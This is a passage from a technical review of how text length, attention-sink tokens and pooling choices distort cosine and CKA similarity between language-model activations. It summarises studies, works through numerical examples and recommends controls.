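Mitra and Kumar tested the effect on code. Across 164 programming problems and four models, the ratio of the shorter program's length to the longer one's explained 52–75% of the variation in how close Python was to other languages. For sentence pairs in Mistral-7B, the same length ratio explained 23% of the variation in English–French similarity and 33% in English–German. They conclude that Python looks like a hub for other languages because its programs are short. However, their formula predicts lower cosines for shorter programs, so length could explain why Python's closeness varies across problems, but not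 why Python looks close overall.

They also found that CKA, computed over words shared by the two texts, hardly depended on length in Mistral. Its average was 0.9997, so it had almost no room to vary. Small samples inflate ordinary CKA, which may partly explain the high average, since some of these sentence pairs may have shared as few as three words.

Two studies cast doubt on whether length itself affects similarity. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) correlated each dimension of 4,410 text vectors with length relative to the original text, and concluded that length alone was unlikely to change the cosine much. But the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2, whereas chance would produce only about 0.015 with that many independent examples. Weak correlations in many dimensions can also add up to a larger effect on the cosine. The conclusion may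 still hold for that encoder, as it nearly does for mpnet.

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* argues that changes of meaning within a text, combined with pooling, cause the effects usually attributed to length. To separate changes of meaning from length, it builds longer texts by repeating one sentence up to ten times, joining consecutive sentences, or joining random ones. The two-part model is partly consistent with this argument, because repeating a sentence with the same local parts leaves the average unchanged. The number of different local parts therefore matters, not the number of tokens. In ordinary text, however, both numbers usually increase together.

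### Controlling for position and length

The simplest remedy is to compare texts of equal length. If shortening the texts would remove too much, a researcher can compare each text only with others in the same length band and average the results over the bands. Liu and Shu did this with five bands. For DeBERTa, the difference between the two political groups fell from 3.96 to 1.09 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. For the other two encoders, the difference was close to zero.

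A regression on pairs can include length as another variable. For mean pooling, $1/m + 1/n$ is a reasonable choice because, by the formula, the cosine falls roughly in proportion to this sum when the texts are fairly long. For last tokens, the difference in length is more relevant because it determines how far apart the two positions are. Even a crude adjustment can help. When Liu and Shu added average word count to their regression, the difference between the groups fell from 0.0089 to 0.0024.

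To remove the effect of position, a researcher can average the activations at each index over many texts, then subtract that average from each token's activation at the same index before pooling or comparing. These averages are less reliable at later indices, because fewer texts are long enough to reach them and those texts may differ in kind from shorter ones. After the subtraction, later tokens still have more context than earlier ones, and averages over more tokens are still less noisy.

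Subtracting only the overall mean does not reliably remove length effects. After Liu and Shu did so, DeBERTa's average cosine was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Subtracting the mean can also reverse a real difference. In an earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers who saw an idea from an AI system produced more similar stories than those who did not. Raw cosines from three encoders showed the same difference, but centered cosines showed the opposite for all three.

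The reversal happened because the AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall mean. Subtracting the mean left them with short vectors, and cosine similarity ignores length, so small and largely random differences counted as much as large ones. Centering does not change the squared distance between each story and the average of the others in its group, and this measure reproduced the original result.

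Controlling for length can also remove part of a real effect. A terse style produces short texts, so comparing terse and wordy writers only at equal lengths leaves out one of the main differences between them. Reporting the result with and without this control shows how much of the style's apparent effect depends on length.

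## What do attention-sink tokens do to similarity scores?

The first token of a text can distort a similarity score more than all the other tokens combined. In the middle layers of most decoders, its activation has a norm hundreds or thousands of times that of an ordinary token and points in almost the same direction regardless of the text. Including it when averaging activations across tokens can make two unrelated texts look identical and shrink the apparent effect of every feature almost to zero.

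### How sinks and massive activations arise together

Attention sinks usually have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions that give the vector a very large norm, or length. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how both develop in the Llama and Qwen families.

The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This moves its activation towards a direction $s$ to which one or two early feed-forward networks respond very strongly. For Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues approximate the network's output in an affected dimension as

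$$\lambda\,(s \cdot \tilde{h})^2$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the rescaled activation that enters the network. The constant $\lambda$ is very large in only a few dimensions, and few tokens align well with $s$, so only a few values explode. Later layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The large values therefore stay in the residual stream until one or more late layers add values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

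| Model | Layers | Massive activations appear in layer | Massive activations disappear in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

The massive activation then helps create the attention sink. Before each attention step, the model rescales every activation to a standard length. When a few dimensions are far larger than the rest, rescaling shrinks the others to nearly zero and leaves nearly the same vector for every token with massive activations. Attention heads can learn to attend to this vector when no other token is relevant.

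Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first in a text. Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabularies of seven models at position 0, and at least 98% of the tokens developed massive activations, though they rarely did so later in a text. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, gave LLaMA-3.2-1B strings of five random tokens with no start token, and the first token still developed them. In one example, one dimension of the first token had a value of 8.8 at the input to the feed-forward network that produces the massive activations, while all other dimensions were below 2. When the researchers fed this network random vectors, it produced massive activations if the largest value was in that dimension, but not if it was in either of two other dimensions.

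Mao and colleagues dispute part of the earlier explanation of how the network produces the large values. The squared formula assumes that one nonlinear step leaves its input almost unchanged, but they found this to be approximately true in only one of six models. Both accounts imply that the first token's meaning has little to do with how the large values arise.

Many models place a special start token at position 0, and this token becomes the sink. Qwen3-4B does not, so the first token of the text takes this role. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this model questions, math problems and other texts of about 10 to over 1,000 tokens. Massive activations always appeared at layer 7, and from that layer on, the first token's activation had nearly the same norm and direction for all the inputs.

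The starting layer is less certain for some models. Shi and colleagues list layer 6 for Llama-3.1-8B, but another group found very large first-token activations in almost all layers of the closely related LLaMA3 8B. A researcher can settle this for a given model by plotting the norm of each token at each layer.

### One token dominates the text

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured how much a massive activation dominates a text's activations. They passed about 7,500 school math problems through six models with 410 million to about 8 billion parameters. The norm of the start token typically rose by a factor of $10^3$ to $10^4$ within the first few layers. At the same depth, the start token became a sink in most attention heads, and the text's activations concentrated along very few directions.

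To measure this concentration, they put a text's activations into a matrix $X$ with one row per token and calculated its singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. The square of the first, $\sigma_1^2$, is the largest sum of squared projections that the tokens can have on any single direction. Dividing each squared singular value by the sum of them all gives shares $p_j$, whose entropy is

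$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy is high when the activations spread evenly over many directions and near zero when one direction accounts for almost everything. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single long vector forces it down. Let $M = \lVert x_0 \rVert^2$ be the squared norm of the first token and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all the others. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the first token, then

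$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ne 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

The proof uses the first token's direction. The first token's squared projection onto this direction is $M$, and the other tokens' squared projections sum to $\alpha R$. Since $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum of squared projections onto any one direction, it is at least $M + \alpha R$. The leading direction's share of the total squared norm is therefore at least $(M + \alpha R)/(M + R)$, which approaches 1 as $M$ grows.

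In the two-part model from earlier, with a topic strength of $a = 1$, a local strength of $b = 3$ and 20 tokens, each token has a squared norm of 10, so $R = 200$. The leading direction accounts for 14.5% of the total. Adding a perpendicular sink with a norm of 1,000 gives $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ and raises that share to 99.98%.

In the real models, the layer-to-layer change in the start token's norm correlated at -0.9 with the change in entropy, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. Its correlation with the change in the share of heads that had a sink, measured one layer later, was weaker, at 0.58. LLaMA3 8B was an extreme outlier because its start token's norm was so large in almost every layer that there was little change to correlate.

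An intervention gives stronger evidence of cause. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the start token. The start token's norm was then at most twice that of other tokens, the sinks disappeared, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B develop massive activations in several stages, and they had to intervene on every stage to prevent the fall in entropy entirely. In some models, sinks persisted even when entropy stayed high.

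Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call this fall in entropy "compression" and suggest that it helps explain why middle layers often give the best text representations. But the theorem applies to a table that includes the sink and implies nothing about the other rows. In the worked example, deleting the sink's row restores the original entropy without changing any other activation. Low entropy over all tokens is therefore poor evidence that the ordinary tokens have become more alike or lost detail.

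### The effect on an average

To see what the same sink does to mean pooling, suppose that each text consists of the 20 ordinary tokens and one sink, and that the sink is identical in every text. Dividing by 21 does not affect the cosine, so we can work with sums. The sink contributes a vector of length 1,000, the topic one of length 20, and the local parts one of length $3\sqrt{20}$, or 13.4. The cosines are

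$$\cos_{\text{unrelated}} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}580} = 0.9994 \qquad \cos_{\text{same topic}} = \frac{1{,}000{,}400}{1{,}000{,}580} = 0.9998$$

With the sink included, every pair of texts scores above 0.999. Sharing a topic adds only 0.0004 to the cosine, compared with 0.69 without the sink. The common 16-bit number formats cannot reliably represent such a small difference near 1, so a program that calculates the cosines in one of them may lose it entirely.

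Much smaller sinks also matter:

| Norm of the sink, relative to an ordinary token | Unrelated texts | Same topic | Effect of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sink | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 times | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 100 times | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.004 |
| 316 times (a norm of 1,000) | 0.9994 | 0.9998 | 0.0004 |

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the ratio of the first token's activation norm to that of the other tokens falls from over 1,000 to below 10 near the end of the network, mainly because the other tokens' norms grow. Similarity scores based on a mean that includes the first token could therefore show almost no effect of topic in the middle layers and a moderate effect at the end, even if the ordinary tokens represented the topic equally well throughout.

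This depth profile also matters for the image experiment by Wang and colleagues, who averaged over whole prompts, including the first token. Their main comparison used the final layer of Qwen3-14B, where massive activations have disappeared, according to Sun and colleagues. A sink is therefore less likely to explain the weak result with prompts at that layer than in the middle of the network.

Concatenating all the tokens has the same problem as averaging, because the sink contributes 1,000,000 to the dot product of any two texts. Max pooling also keeps the sink's large positive values. Comparing tokens one by one limits the sink's effect, because cosine doesn't depend on the tokens' norms. With best match, the two texts' sinks pair with each other at a cosine near 1, which raises the average over 21 tokens by just under 0.05.

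### When centering removes a sink

Subtracting the mean over all texts removes a sink completely if the sink contributes the same vector to every text's average. A decoder's fixed start token does this when all the texts have the same number of tokens, because its activation is the same in every text. In that case, subtracting the mean restores the scores of 0.69 and 0 in the example.

Texts of different lengths break this condition. In a mean over 21 tokens, the sink's contribution has a length of 1,000/21, or 47.6, and one more ordinary token reduces it to 45.5. The difference of 2.2 is more than twice the topic's contribution of about 0.95, so a single extra token can have more influence than a change of topic. Centering sums instead of means avoids this particular problem, because the sink contributes 1,000 to every sum. Sums and means give the same raw cosine, but different cosines once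 we subtract a shared mean.

Small variations in the sink itself can do similar harm when the first word takes this role. If its norm is 1% above average, centering leaves 10 units of the original 1,000. That is half the topic's 20 units and close to the 13.4 from the local parts. The table gives the cosines after centering when both sinks deviate from the average by the same percentage:

| Deviation in norm | Unrelated, both longer | Same topic, both longer | Unrelated, one longer and one shorter | Same topic, one longer and one shorter |
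|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.74 | -0.15 | 0.44 |
| 2% | 0.41 | 0.82 | -0.41 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.94 | -0.81 | -0.68 |

At 2%, two unrelated texts can score 0.41 while two on the same topic score 0. Shi and colleagues describe the first token's norm in Qwen3-4B as highly consistent across inputs but give no percentage, so it is unclear which row of the table applies.

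Scaling each pooled vector to length 1 before centering largely solves the problems with norm and text length. The sink's part of the scaled vector is then about 0.9997 for every text, and a 1% change in the sink's norm changes this by less than 0.00001, which is tiny compared with the topic's part of 0.02. Scaling doesn't help if the sink's direction varies. Two sinks with a norm of 1,000 and a cosine of 0.9999 still differ by a vector of length 14.

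### Cosines near 1 for random words

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared concepts in four models, using 12 related pairs and 12 pairs of synonyms. In the decoders, averaging over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random ones, because a single early token dominated the average. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore excluded position 0 from the averages for all decoders.

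Excluding the sink made the cosines usable, but unrelated concepts still scored above 0. In layer 8 of Phi-3-mini, random pairs averaged 0.805, higher than the synonyms at 0.689. The cosines therefore still need to be compared with a baseline of unrelated texts.

Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B, a decoder, with those of the encoder in FLAN-T5-base, after excluding position 0. The control was the same comparison between untrained copies of both models with random weights. One measure was orthogonal Procrustes analysis, which scores how well one set of vectors fits another after the best possible rotation.

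| Models | Nearest-neighbour overlap | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.18–0.30 | 0.013–0.015 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Untrained | 0.05–0.06 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.95 |

The two models score as far less alike when trained than when untrained on CKA and Procrustes, but as more alike on neighbour overlap, which is the expected result. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA and Procrustes result to a few dimensions with very large values, which dominate those two measures more in trained models than in untrained ones.

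The trained scores fit this explanation well. If nearly all the variation in each model lies along one direction, CKA reduces to $r^2$ and the usual normalized Procrustes score reduces to $|r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between the concepts' positions along the two directions. A Procrustes score of 0.11 to 0.12 would then correspond to a CKA of 0.012 to 0.014, very close to the figures in the table.

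Outliers in the trained models do not explain why the untrained models score so high, but CKA's upward bias with few items could. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two unrelated random matrices with $N$ items and $P_1$ and $P_2$ dimensions. It simplifies to

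$$\text{CKA}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{P_1}\right)\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{P_2}\right)}}$$

The 24 pairs contain at most 48 concepts, and the two models have 896 and 768 dimensions. For unrelated data of this size, the formula gives 0.94. The untrained models score lower, at 0.81 to 0.82, so their scores are not evidence that they are aligned. The scores may be lower because the models' activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions. If one dimension dominates each model, as it seems to after training, the formula gives about 0.02 for unrelated data, which is close to the trained score.

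So both explanations are probably right, one for the trained models and the other for the untrained ones. Neither CKA score clearly exceeds what unrelated activations could produce, and the difference between them may mainly reflect how many dimensions have a substantial influence. Murphy and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared image networks with brain recordings. Shuffling the images barely changed ordinary CKA, while a corrected version fell to 0.

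Applying the corrected version to both pairs of models would test this account. However, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a common corrected estimator can give estimates that are far too low when researchers sample both the items and the dimensions, as when they record from only some of a brain's neurons. This matters less for a language model, where all the dimensions are available.

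A single dominant direction could also determine which concepts are nearest neighbours, so neighbour overlap's better result needs an explanation too. A few concepts with extreme activations may account for most of the variation, in which case they would dominate CKA but affect only a few lists of neighbours. Alternatively, the neighbours may come from cosine similarity, which ignores differences in norm.

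Whether the decoders looked distinct from the encoder also depended on the measure. By CKA, the three decoders were more similar to one another (0.16–0.42) than to FLAN-T5's encoder (0.013–0.11). By neighbour overlap, the corresponding ranges were 0.19–0.43 and 0.10–0.40, which largely overlap. These figures are weaker evidence about the models than about the measures, because there were so few concepts and only one pair of models had untrained controls.

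### Sinks after position 0

Dropping position 0 does not always remove every attention sink. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, examined 11 model families on long solutions to math problems. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the chat-template tokens at positions 1 and 2 were also sinks and behaved like the start token. Llama 2 7B Chat had a second sink at its 11th token.

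The DeepSeek model had other sinks at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530. Their activations were ordinary up to layer 22, where a feed-forward network turned them towards the start token's direction and made them several orders of magnitude longer than ordinary activations. Wong and colleagues call these secondary sinks. They can appear at any position, usually on tokens with little meaning, and last for between 2 and 22 layers. The researchers found them in the Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ families and in the math versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. The sinks were weak or absent in small base models and stronger after training on large amounts of mathematical text.

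Secondary sinks are harder to deal with than a fixed start token because some texts have them and others do not. Suppose that two texts have 1,000 ordinary tokens each, with the same topic and local strengths as before, and that the researcher has already dropped position 0. The topic now contributes a vector of length 1,000 to the sum, and one secondary sink with a norm of 1,000 contributes just as much:

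| Secondary sink in | Unrelated texts | Same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Neither text | 0 | 0.99 |
| One text | 0 | 0.70 |
| Both texts | 0.50 | 0.996 |

A secondary sink acts like an extra feature that texts can share. If mathematical solutions have secondary sinks more often than stories do, two unrelated solutions will look alike partly for this reason. The effect will also appear and disappear with depth, because these sinks last for only some layers.

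Fine-tuning can also introduce new sinks. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (Anand, Cappellazzo et al., 2025) examines a Llama model fine-tuned to transcribe speech from sound and video. After fine-tuning, the model had sinks at positions 20 and 21 as well as at position 0, all with extreme values in the same dimensions. The sinks had high cosine similarities with one another, while ordinary tokens were almost perpendicular to them. Comparing average activations before and after fine-tuning could therefore show a large change that comes from the two new sinks, which are uninformative tokens.

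Anand and colleagues also showed that changing an activation's direction is enough to create a sink. When they turned the activations at positions 20 and 21 towards those of ordinary tokens, without changing their norms, the sinks and massive activations disappeared. When they turned the activation of an ordinary token at position 10 towards that of the first token, the ordinary token became a sink.

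This shared direction makes sinks easy to find. Wong and colleagues flag any token whose activation has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's activation in the same layer. Checking the norms is a useful second test, especially in the early layers, before the first token has developed its massive activation.

### Why last tokens mostly escape

The last token is rarely a sink, so comparing last tokens usually avoids the problem. Its activation still takes in some information from the sink through attention, but an attention head that focuses on a sink adds very little. Each head adds a weighted sum of value vectors, one computed from each token, and Wong and colleagues found that the value vectors of sinks are much shorter than those of other tokens.

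The two main exceptions are texts with only one token and no start token, and texts that end in punctuation. In a one-token text, the last token is also the first, so nearly all single words compared this way will look the same in the middle layers. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can also develop massive activations, because some attention heads make these tokens attend mainly to themselves, much as the first token has to. Two unrelated texts that end in such tokens could then have a last-token cosine near 1. The small remaining differences could still store the preceding sentence, as in the reconstruction experiments described earlier.

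Matching tokens by word can give misleading similarity scores in models without a start token. If one text begins with "Paris" and another ends with it, the first "Paris" is a sink and the second is an ordinary token, so their cosine may be close to 0. "Paris" and "Bread" at the start of two texts may have a cosine close to 1 because both are sinks.

### Comparing the remedies

The worked example with 20 ordinary tokens and one sink gives these results:

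| Remedy | Unrelated texts | Same topic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9994 | 0.9998 | Hides the effect of topic |
| Exclude the sink | 0 | 0.69 | Misses sinks at unexpected positions |
| Scale each token to length 1, then average | 0.02 | 0.69 | Also changes the weights of ordinary tokens |
| Center, with an identical sink and equal lengths | 0 | 0.69 | Fails if the sink or the text length varies |
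| Center, with sink norms 2% above or below average | -0.41 to 0.41 | 0 to 0.82 | Sink can outweigh topic |
| Rank pairs by raw cosine | Lower rank | Higher rank | Does not measure the size of the effect |

The most direct remedy is to exclude the sink from the average and keep the other tokens. In a model without a start token, however, this discards the first word. One solution is to place the same token before every text and exclude that token instead. Nearly any token becomes a sink at position 0 and few do later, so the added token should replace the first word as the sink. It also gives every text the same small amount of extra context, which is usually a minor drawback.

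Scaling each token's activation to length 1 before averaging works even if the researcher has not located the sinks. In the example, the sink then has the same weight as each of the other 20 tokens and adds only 0.02 to the cosine of unrelated texts. Scaling also removes differences in norm between ordinary tokens. For instance, if content words have longer activations than function words, they lose the extra weight they would have in a plain average.

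Rank-based measures are more robust than they might seem, given that every cosine is above 0.999. When an identical sink dominates two sums, their cosine is approximately

$$\cos \approx 1 - \frac{d^2}{2M}$$

where $d$ is the Euclidean distance between the sums of the ordinary tokens, and $M$ is again the sink's squared norm. The pairs therefore remain in order of this distance, although all the scores are close to 1. Neighbour overlap based on cosine also tolerates small changes in the sink's norm, since these barely change the angle between two averages. Euclidean distance has no such protection, so Information Imbalance in its usual form can mistake a difference in norm for a difference between texts. If the sink's direction varies, neither version is safe.

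For most comparisons of averages, it is best to exclude all tokens that have a sink's direction or an extreme norm, then subtract the mean of the remaining tokens. The analysis can be checked by repeating it with each token scaled to length 1. If a feature's apparent effect changes greatly, a few tokens with large norms may be responsible, and a plot of norms by position will usually show which ones.

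### Models with weaker sinks

Some architectures make massive activations much smaller. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and changed one part of the design or training at a time:

| Design | Perplexity | Share of heads with a sink | Largest activation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling after each attention or feed-forward step | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
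| Bounded function in place of the usual rescaling | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Gate that can reduce each attention head's output | 10.1 | 6% | 186 |
| Trained only on predictions late in long texts | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

The bounded function, DynamicTanh, limits each dimension separately. It produced more attention sinks than the standard design but much smaller activations. Training only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context produced fewer sinks than the standard design but a largest activation ten times as high. Whether an average is distorted depends on the norms of the activations, so attention patterns are a poor guide to it. The table gives the largest values without comparing them to those of ordinary tokens, so even the smaller ones could matter.

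*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, lists gates like this one among the main ways of reducing sinks. Other methods change the softmax function, which forces each token's attention weights to sum to 1, or give attention a learned alternative to the sink token. Such changes do not always remove massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found them at the start token in OpenAI's GPT OSS models, where each head can withhold some of its attention from the text.

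The survey also covers encoders such as BERT, where sinks tend to form at the special classification and separator tokens. Because these tokens can attend to the whole text, their activations vary with the input, unlike those of a decoder's start token, so centering may remove less of them.

Newer designs may also make sinks harder to track. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that replace some of their attention layers with linear attention, which requires less computation. Their sink tokens ranked lower in activation size than those of models with full attention, and the token with the largest activation changed more often from one layer to the next. In these models, a researcher needs to check both norms and attention at each layer instead of using a single layer to choose which tokens to exclude.

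## Which pooling suits which question?

Several studies compare pooling rules directly, but they measure how well a researcher can read a property out of the pooled activations or use it for a task, not whether the property drives the activations' similarity. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random text with the property a higher score than a random text without it. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

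For a property with two equally common values, a short formula shows how read-out and similarity differ. Scale every pooled vector to length 1, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the average vectors of the texts with and without the property. The average cosine of pairs that share a value then exceeds that of pairs that do not by

$$D_f = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2$$

Comparing two averages measures only the distance between them, whereas a classifier can separate the groups even when their averages are close. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports an example from three chat models. Scoring texts along the line between the two averages gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 for truthfulness and sentiment, while a direction that also accounted for the variation within each group reached 0.96 to 0.98.

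A classifier's failure to detect a property is therefore more informative about similarity than its success. With enough labelled texts, a classifier would easily detect a large distance between the class averages, so a property it cannot detect probably has little effect on cosine similarity under that pooling rule.

### Head-to-head tests

The broadest comparison is PoolBench, in which Agarwal tests 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The concepts range from academic tone to hedging, and most passages have 300 to 500 tokens. For each concept, a linear classifier learns to separate about 700 passages with the concept from 700 without it. These are some of the results, averaged over concepts and models:

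| Rule | AUROC | Average rank among 19 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the averages of four quarters | 0.780 | 4.7 |
| Mean | 0.770 | 7.0 |
| Mean after scaling each token to length 1 | 0.769 | 8.0 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.766 | 12.3 |
| One token at a random position | 0.765 | 7.9 |
| Last token | 0.764 | 13.1 |
| Max pooling | 0.748 | 11.6 |
| First token | 0.502 | 13.0 |

The best pooling rule beat the last token by only 0.016, partly because six concepts were so easy that almost every rule scored above 0.9. On concepts of medium difficulty, such as toxicity and frustration, the gap was 0.042 to 0.113. The ranking of the rules also depended on the model. The last token beat the plain mean in Llama (0.777 against 0.767) but lost to it in Gemma and Mistral.

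The winning rule, which cuts a passage into four consecutive quarters, averages each one, and averages the results, is almost the plain mean. If the quarters are equal in length, it is exactly the mean, and in a passage of at least 300 tokens no token's weight changes by more than about 3%. That seems too little to raise AUROC by 0.01. Either the gain comes from the two concepts with shorter texts, or the code does not match the published definition. Two rules that Agarwal defines identically, as the first token's activation, scored 0.50 and 0.66, which suggests the code is the problem.

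Averaging over the whole passage seems to work well, but even the plain mean's lead over the last token is uncertain. The lead is 6.2 ranks, which is above the threshold for a significant difference in Agarwal's original plan (3.9 ranks) but below the one in the final analysis (8.1).

A single random token did about as well as the last one. Agarwal's passages are extracts, so their last tokens are fairly arbitrary too, and a tone that runs through a passage probably affects almost every token in it. Scaling each token's activation to length 1 before averaging also made hardly any difference to the classifier, which can give no weight to a large component that all passages share. Cosine similarity always includes that component, so scaling can change it greatly when the average includes an attention sink.

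Five concepts, including causation, contrast and hedging, scored at or below chance under every pooling rule. Agarwal concludes that the models do not represent them in a way that pooling could recover, but the low scores may instead come from how the data was built. Causation averaged 0.39, too far below 0.5 to be random variation with 1,400 passages. For these concepts, Agarwal made the passages without the concept by copying the passages with it and removing words such as "because". If a passage is in the training set and its near-copy is in the test set, the classifier can recognize the passage and give the copy the wrong label. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split would show whether this happened.

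*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports a better result for the last token. It compares the last token with the mean and with a form of max pooling, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, which makes 12 comparisons. The last token was significantly better in eight and never significantly worse. Six of those eight were against max pooling, which scored every token along a direction learned from last tokens and kept the highest score. That direction may not suit other tokens. The mean had its own learned direction and was significantly worse than the last token only twice, by 0.016 and 0.013, both times on whether an answer to a question was true. For the sentiment of customer reviews, the mean was slightly better than the last token in all three models, though not significantly.

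Averaging did much better than using the last token in a study of AI agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the step at which an agent's failed attempt at a task went wrong. Its method collects the activations of all the steps in many failed attempts, finds the directions in which these activations are largest, and flags the step with the smallest component along a chosen band of those directions. On one set of attempts with at most ten steps each, the method found the right step 39.15% of the time with averages over each step's tokens, and 29.10% with last tokens. Across two models and four data sets, averaging was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other.

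This method uses the directions where activations are largest instead of training a classifier, so it is closer to a similarity measurement than the other tests are. But it may exaggerate the advantage of averaging. In their other checks, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues change one setting and leave the rest at the values they had chosen for averaging. If they did the same here, they tested the last token with a layer and a band of directions chosen for averaging.

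For environmental, social and governance content in financial texts, the best rule varied by topic, but the gaps were small. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the accuracies for Qwen-3-8B were:

| Topic | Last token | Mean | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 95.1% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| Social | 90.3% | 91.1% | 92.2% |

Most of these prompts place the sentence before or after a question about the topic and end with words such as "Answer:", so at the last token the model is about to output whether the topic is present. For governance, the researchers tried seven wordings in each of three models. In every model, last-token accuracy was lowest with the bare sentence and 3 to 5 percentage points higher with the best wording. Accuracy with mean pooling varied by only 0.6 to 2.4 points across the wordings. A question at the end of a prompt can therefore make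 a property easier to find at the last token, so comparisons of last tokens need to use the same wording.

The same researchers also built paragraphs of ten sentences and varied how many were about the topic. The score from averaged activations had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.93 with that number. The pooling rule that had been most accurate on single sentences, usually last-token or max pooling, had correlations of 0.61 to 0.89. The best rule for deciding whether a topic is present may therefore not be the best for measuring how much of a text is about it.

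In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations distinguish rhetorical questions from real requests for information, using Twitter and Reddit posts and two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. They scored each post by its position along the line between the average rhetorical and average informational activations, which is close to what $D_f$ measures. In early layers, mean pooling and the last token both gave an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers, the last token generally did better and reached about 0.8. Averaging didn't improve trained classifiers either.

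Length may have contributed to these scores. The 1% of Reddit posts that scored as most rhetorical averaged 189 tokens, about three times the average for the data set. A direction learned from the Twitter posts also ranked long Reddit posts highest, but mostly different ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that "rhetorical" covers several properties, from the stance of a long argument to the sarcasm of a short question. Researchers should divide such a feature into narrower ones before measuring its effect on similarity.

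### Where the property sits in the text

These results look less contradictory once we consider which tokens can contain each property:

| Property | Tokens that can reflect it | Better read-out |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of a long extract | Most of them | Mean, by a small margin |
| Sentiment of a review | Many | About equal |
| Mistake within an agent's step | Any part of the step | Mean |
| Amount of a paragraph on a topic | Those in each relevant sentence | Mean |
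| Truth of an answer | Those after the decisive word | Last token, by a small margin |
| Rhetorical intent | Those after the question and its context | Last token, in deeper layers |

In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", nothing before "Sydney" makes the sentence false. Because of the causal mask, the earlier activations cannot reflect the mistake, so averaging them with the last one weakens the signal. Averaging is less of a problem for detecting hostility in a review, because a hostile review usually contains hostile words from beginning to end.

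This also fits *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir et al.), which found that averages stay stable under random input noise. That stability should help when many words support a property, and hurt when the property depends on a single word, such as "not".

However, this explanation was made after the fact, and it does not explain why the last token beat the mean in Llama but not in Mistral on the same passages, or why max pooling suited social content better than environmental content. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by moving the same property to different places in otherwise identical texts.

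### Recommended comparisons

The read-out tests show where a property is available, and the similarity studies in earlier sections show what happens when someone compares those tokens. Together they suggest the following choices:

| Question about two texts | Comparison | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Do they share a lasting property, such as topic, language or register? | Mean of the ordinary tokens | Equal lengths and no sinks |
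| Do they share syntax or word order? | Concatenation of the same number of tokens | Texts with the same parts of speech in another order |
| Does the model represent a word or entity in the same way? | Last token of that word or name in each text | Same position, with the relevant context before it |
| Is the model about to say the same thing? | Last token, late layers | Identical final token |
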